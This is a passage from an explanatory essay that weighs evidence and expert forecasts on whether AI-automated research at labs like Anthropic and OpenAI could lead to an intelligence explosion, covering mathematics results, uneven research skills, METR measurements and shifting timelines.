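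His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Ord objects that such systems are beginning to automate proof but have shown little sign of coming up with powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that the model solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know which changes make its models better, so trying one idea after another would be very valuable.

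His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew about its central technique, attention, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Current AI is very good at combining known ideas, so it might find the next such design sooner than people would.

This is a plausible account of where some progress comes from, but it relies on our knowing now which combination worked. A system looking for that combination in 2015 would have had many others to try, and would have needed computing power to train a model with each one.

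Naam and Patel disagree most about whether AI's past usefulness is a good guide to its future usefulness. Naam's figure is based on how much AI has helped so far, while Patel expects the help to jump once AI can do the whole job. Mathematics gives Patel some support. AI contributed almost nothing to research mathematics in 2023, and a forecast for 2026 based on that would have been badly wrong. But the jump in AI research will be as large only if the remaining parts of the job are like mathematics, with clear goals and quick checks. Naam thinks real research is harder than the tests suggest.

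Patel notes that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI evidently finds the agents worth using, but spending on them doesn't measure research progress. A sevenfold rise in use could bring much less than a sevenfold rise in discoveries.

### The research skills that lag

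AI does some parts of research much better than others. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the test results that Anthropic and OpenAI published for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they seldom succeeded at complex debugging problems, which require finding out why something has gone wrong.

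The evidence on research judgement is mixed too. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) found that language models' ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's, though a highly rated idea may still fail when someone tries it. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste (the choice of ideas) and execution.

If Patel is right about the transformer, AI could find many improvements by combining known ideas, without much originality. Weak debugging would still slow its progress, because a researcher learns little from a failed experiment until someone works out whether the idea or the code caused the failure.

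There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice was at least as good as the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time by April 2026. Choosing one step well is easier than directing a project for months, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Still, skill at deciding what to do next would let a laboratory get more research done with the same chips.

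These uneven skills also matter for interpreting METR's main figure, which comes from scores on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is uncertain how such scores relate to broader real-world ability. Models are also nearing full marks on more of Anthropic's tests, which leaves less room to measure further gains. If the rate of improvement on the index doubles, the rate of improvement at research may therefore have risen by much more or much less.

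### Forecasts

Some forecasters have sharply shortened their timelines as this evidence has come in. Patel changed his mind about superintelligence within about three months, and Cotra thinks METR's assessment points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

Naam does not expect a sudden intelligence explosion soon, but he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

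These forecasts are informed opinions, and we should not count them as separate evidence for an explosion. Cotra's argument rests on METR's assessment of one company, and Patel cites the same assessment. If METR has overestimated how much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI, a forecast that relies on that speed-up will probably be too early.

Forecasters were much more cautious a year earlier. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that by 2029 effective computation (training computation multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast. By October 2026 the best estimate for one company was already close to a doubling, and a threefold increase was just outside the 95 per cent interval.

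The study was about a faster pace, which a weak feedback loop could produce with a great many chips. Tadepalli's simulations do address self-sustaining acceleration, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. Anthropic's internal estimates of its algorithmic progress would make the simulations more precise, but Anthropic removed those estimates, along with other evidence, from METR's assessment. Ord's test for a path to infinity also requires the length of each round of improvement, which the published measurements do not include.
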